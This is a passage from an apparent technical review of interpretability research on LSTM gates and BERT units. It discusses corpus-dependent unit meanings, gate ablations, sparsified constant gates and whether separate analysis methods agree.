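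### Units that change meaning between texts

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on which texts are used to examine it. The researchers looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in the last layer of BERT, a transformer. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to those about historical events with dates. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people handling objects such as documents and business cards.

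Across four collections of text, the units examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single units. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for mixtures, 80% of those for single units, and 14% of sets chosen at random, which they didn't know were random.

The same doubt applies to Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, who recognised patterns for about 40 of 256 units from lists of five places. If random places had seemed meaningful 14% of the time, they would have found patterns for about 36 units by chance. Their patterns may still be real, since the rate could be quite different for five short strings of letters than for ten sentences. Such lists therefore need a baseline of random places, mixed in with the real ones.

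A correlation over thousands of positions is less vulnerable because it covers the unit's whole range, including positions where the unit's value stays low. However, Hahn and Baroni calculated theirs on text from the same Wikipedia corpus they used for training. Repeating the measurement on novels or transcribed conversation would show whether the unit follows word ends in general.

### What happens without a gate

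If a network works equally well without a gate, that gate's match with boundaries cannot be essential. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) tested eight variants of the LSTM in 5,400 training runs, the largest comparison of this kind. Three variants each had one gate fixed at 1. The tasks were speech recognition, handwriting recognition and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales, and each variant was tuned separately for each task. None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. The forget gate and the function that squashes the cell value before output were the most critical parts.

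Other researchers kept only the forget gate. Wu and King proposed such a network in *Investigating gated recurrent neural networks for speech synthesis*, and *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) reports that it performed as well as a standard LSTM. The 2018 paper's own version was at least as accurate as the standard LSTM on classification tasks, and often much more accurate.

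Levy and colleagues removed the output gate from word-level language models whose candidates depended only on the current word. Perplexity rose from 80.5 to 81.6 in the medium model and from 76.0 to 78.5 in the large one. Both models still had slightly lower perplexity than the full LSTM, so the patterns that Hiebert and colleagues found in output gates are probably not essential for predicting text.

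Removing all the gates did much more harm. It raised the large model's perplexity from 78.8 to 126.1 and, in English-to-German translation, lowered BLEU from 38.2 to 26.5. A translation model whose gates responded only to the current word reached 37.0, so tracking context accounted for only a small part of the gates' benefit.

These experiments show which gates a network can learn to work without. A network that has a forget gate may still rely on it for something that another network would do differently. Finding out which gates a given network relies on requires a method that starts with all the gates in place.

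### Gates that become constant

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2019), in *Structured Sparsification of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, let training decide which gates should respond to the text. In one version of their method, they multiply everything in a gate's formula except the bias by an extra number $z$:

$$f_t = \sigma\big((W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1})\,z + b_f\big)$$

Training pushes $z$ towards zero unless letting the gate respond to the text improves the predictions enough. When $z$ is zero, the gate stays at $\sigma(b_f)$ whatever the text, so it cannot mark a boundary. The same method can also remove whole units.

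The table shows language models trained on the Penn Treebank. Lobacheva and colleagues count the candidate as a gate, so each unit has four gates. For the large model, they used a different method that removes small weights.

| Network layer | Units kept | Constant gates in those units |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level | 404 of 1,000 | 53 of 1,616 (3%) |
| Small word-level, first | 52 of 200 | 11 of 208 (5%) |
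| Small word-level, second | 108 of 200 | 83 of 432 (19%) |
| Large word-level, first | 252 of 1,500 | 127 of 1,008 (13%) |
| Large word-level, second | 394 of 1,500 | 158 of 1,576 (10%) |

The character-level model improved from 1.454 to 1.425 bits per character, the small word-level model from a perplexity of 114.4 to 104.5, and the large one from 78.6 to 77.8. Removing weights probably helped the character-level and small word-level models because the original networks had overfitted their training text. Removing units and weights without treating gates specially gave about the same scores, so making gates constant had almost no effect on performance.

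In the character-level model, 97% of the gates in the remaining units responded to the text. Lobacheva and colleagues suggest that predicting characters is harder than predicting words and requires the whole gate mechanism. Many of these gates could follow word boundaries, but a gate that reacts only to the letter "e" would also count as responsive.

In the second layer of the small word-level model, many units had only one responsive gate, the output gate. With the others constant, the cell value drifts in one direction until its tanh is nearly 1 or −1, so the unit's hidden activation is just the output gate's value or its negative. These units had no useful long-term memory and reacted mainly to the latest words. Units with four responsive gates were usually still affected by words from 20 to 100 steps back.

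These output gates were clearly in use, although Levy and colleagues' models did well without any. Both can be true because output gates, when present, can do work that other parts of the network would otherwise do.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, took single cells out of trained LSTMs and fed them simple signals, such as an input that jumps once to a new value. This separated cells that settle quickly from cells that settle slowly, and ablations confirmed that some of the measurements identified important cells. The study did not use language data. The method has a drawback for studying boundaries, because an isolated cell no longer receives signals from other units, which the number units' gates seem to depend on.

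### When separate methods agree

The evidence is stronger when methods that could have failed separately give the same result. Lakretz and colleagues found the two number units by ablation, without looking at their gates, and Lu and colleagues' measure of influence picked out the same two from 650 cells. If the two measures were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 1 in 211,000. A gate pattern that recurred in 19 of 20 Italian networks is also unlikely to be a coincidence. The strong weights from unit 1150 add a plausible mechanism.

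Hahn and Baroni tested their probe on new words, which guards against it memorising words, but only an ablation could show whether the network uses the boundary unit they found.

Dyer and colleagues built their trees without selecting particular units or sentences and without training a probe, which avoids several of these problems. The main remaining doubt, apart from the bias of the splitting procedure, is whether forgetting at those words improved the predictions.

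Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a weakness. Lobacheva and colleagues found that the same gates became constant under two different methods, and they take this as a sign that ordinary LSTMs have the same structure. But both methods penalise weights during training, and the penalty could produce the structure. Likewise, the ablations that brought accuracy close to chance and Lu and colleagues' ranking both used short template sentences. On natural sentences, removing the plural unit was the only ablation that hurt performance much.
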